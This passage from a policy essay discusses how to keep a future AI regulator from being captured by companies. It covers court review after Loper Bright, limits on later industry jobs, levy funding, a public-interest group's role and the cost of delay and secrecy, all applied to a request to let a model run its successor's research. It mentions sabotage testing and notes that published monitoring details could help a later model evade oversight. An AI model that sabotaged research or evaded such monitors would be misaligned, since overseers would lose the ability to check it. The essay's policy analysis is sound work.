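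*Loper Bright* closes one route to capture. In the Citibank case, the Supreme Court deferred to a regulator whose reading of the law helped the bank. Now a company that won over an agency would still have to persuade a judge who owed the agency no deference. If an AI agency decided that using a model for a company's own research was not "deployment", a court could disagree.

The ruling helps companies at least as much, because they can more easily overturn a strict interpretation. They have the money to sue and can show what that interpretation cost them, while a member of the public who fears a catastrophe may have trouble showing the concrete personal injury that federal courts require.

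*Loper Bright* matters much less to the question of whether a risk is unacceptable. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion. When Congress does so, judges check whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. In a 1983 nuclear waste ruling that still stands, the Court also told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An official's forecast of what a model would do if it ran the research to build its successor is that kind of prediction.

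Courts are also much better at reviewing actions than inaction. Since 1985 they have generally presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If the company may start its research unless an official objects, an official can favour it by doing nothing, and there may be no decision for anyone to challenge. Requiring approval first therefore strengthens court review as well as the burden of proof, because the approval is an official act that a court can examine.

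### Limits on jobs and budgets

Restrictions on later employment are meant to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer. The patent study supports these restrictions, though staff at some other agencies seem to have won jobs by being tough. The usual ban on working for companies whose cases an official decided would be especially harsh in AI. There are so few companies that a specialist who had dealt with all of them could be shut out of the industry.

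A narrower ban on taking industry jobs might cover only the few officials who approve or refuse requests, and not the engineers who test models for them. It would protect the decision and do less damage to recruitment. The agency could also pay the banned officials for the period they can't work in industry.

Independent funding protects an agency from companies that threaten its budget, usually by complaining to legislators. A fixed levy would work like Gujarat's central fund for auditors, because no company could cut its payment in response to a strict decision. If the six companies that signed the White House accord equally split IFP's recommended budget for CAISI of $84 million a year, each would pay $14 million. That is 1.4% of $1 billion, the annual research spending at which Anthropic's framework would cover a company.

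A levy doesn't protect a regulator's funding from legislators if Congress still sets the total each year, as it does for the NRC. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. This protected the bureau from legislators, but not from the president. In February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment.

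### A seat for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a more radical safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same power as the regulator to go to court.

The aim is to make capture harder. A company that persuades the official must also persuade the group, which can expose a favour or sue over it. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that a company could capture the group too, so they want other groups to be able to compete for its place. In workplace safety, a trade union could fill the role, because its members know the job and bear the risk.

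For the request to let a model run its successor's research, the group might be a research organisation with its own AI engineers. It could ask why the company had staged only 100 acts of sabotage, and sue if the official approved the project without an answer. Unlike comment periods and published reasons, including the group would also bring an informed opponent into the discussions while the decision is still open.

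The group would have to keep secrets to do this, and supporters who can't see the evidence would have to trust it. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and some of those depend on AI companies for access to models. The company's own staff know far more, and some have publicly supported stricter limits, but many are paid partly in shares. In Laffont and Tirole's model, pressure from opposing groups can add to the distortion instead of cancelling out.

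The closest thing to this in AI so far is the drafting of the European code, in which civil society groups took part alongside companies. Those groups helped write general requirements but had no power over individual decisions.

### The cost in speed and secrecy

These safeguards take time. If the agency allowed 60 days for comments, 30 for the public-interest group's review and 90 for a fast-track appeal, the company would wait about six months for a final answer. By then it might have trained a better model and have to start the process again. A company might accept this for one project a year, but not for every change to its research.

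The delay does less harm if stopping a project is faster than approving one. An official could halt dangerous research at once and explain the decision to a judge within days, as ARI proposes for emergencies. Approval would require the full procedure unless the project fell below a numerical limit set by Congress. Most research would then never reach an official, and the agency could spend its few specialists on requests like this one.

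Secrecy is harder to deal with. Publishing a full account of the company's monitoring could help an attacker or a later model evade it, and competitors would learn from the details of the research. The agency could immediately publish its conclusion, the test results and any waiver, and give the sensitive evidence to an inspector general and a few cleared outsiders. Some officials would still label embarrassing facts sensitive, so someone outside the agency would need the power to release them.
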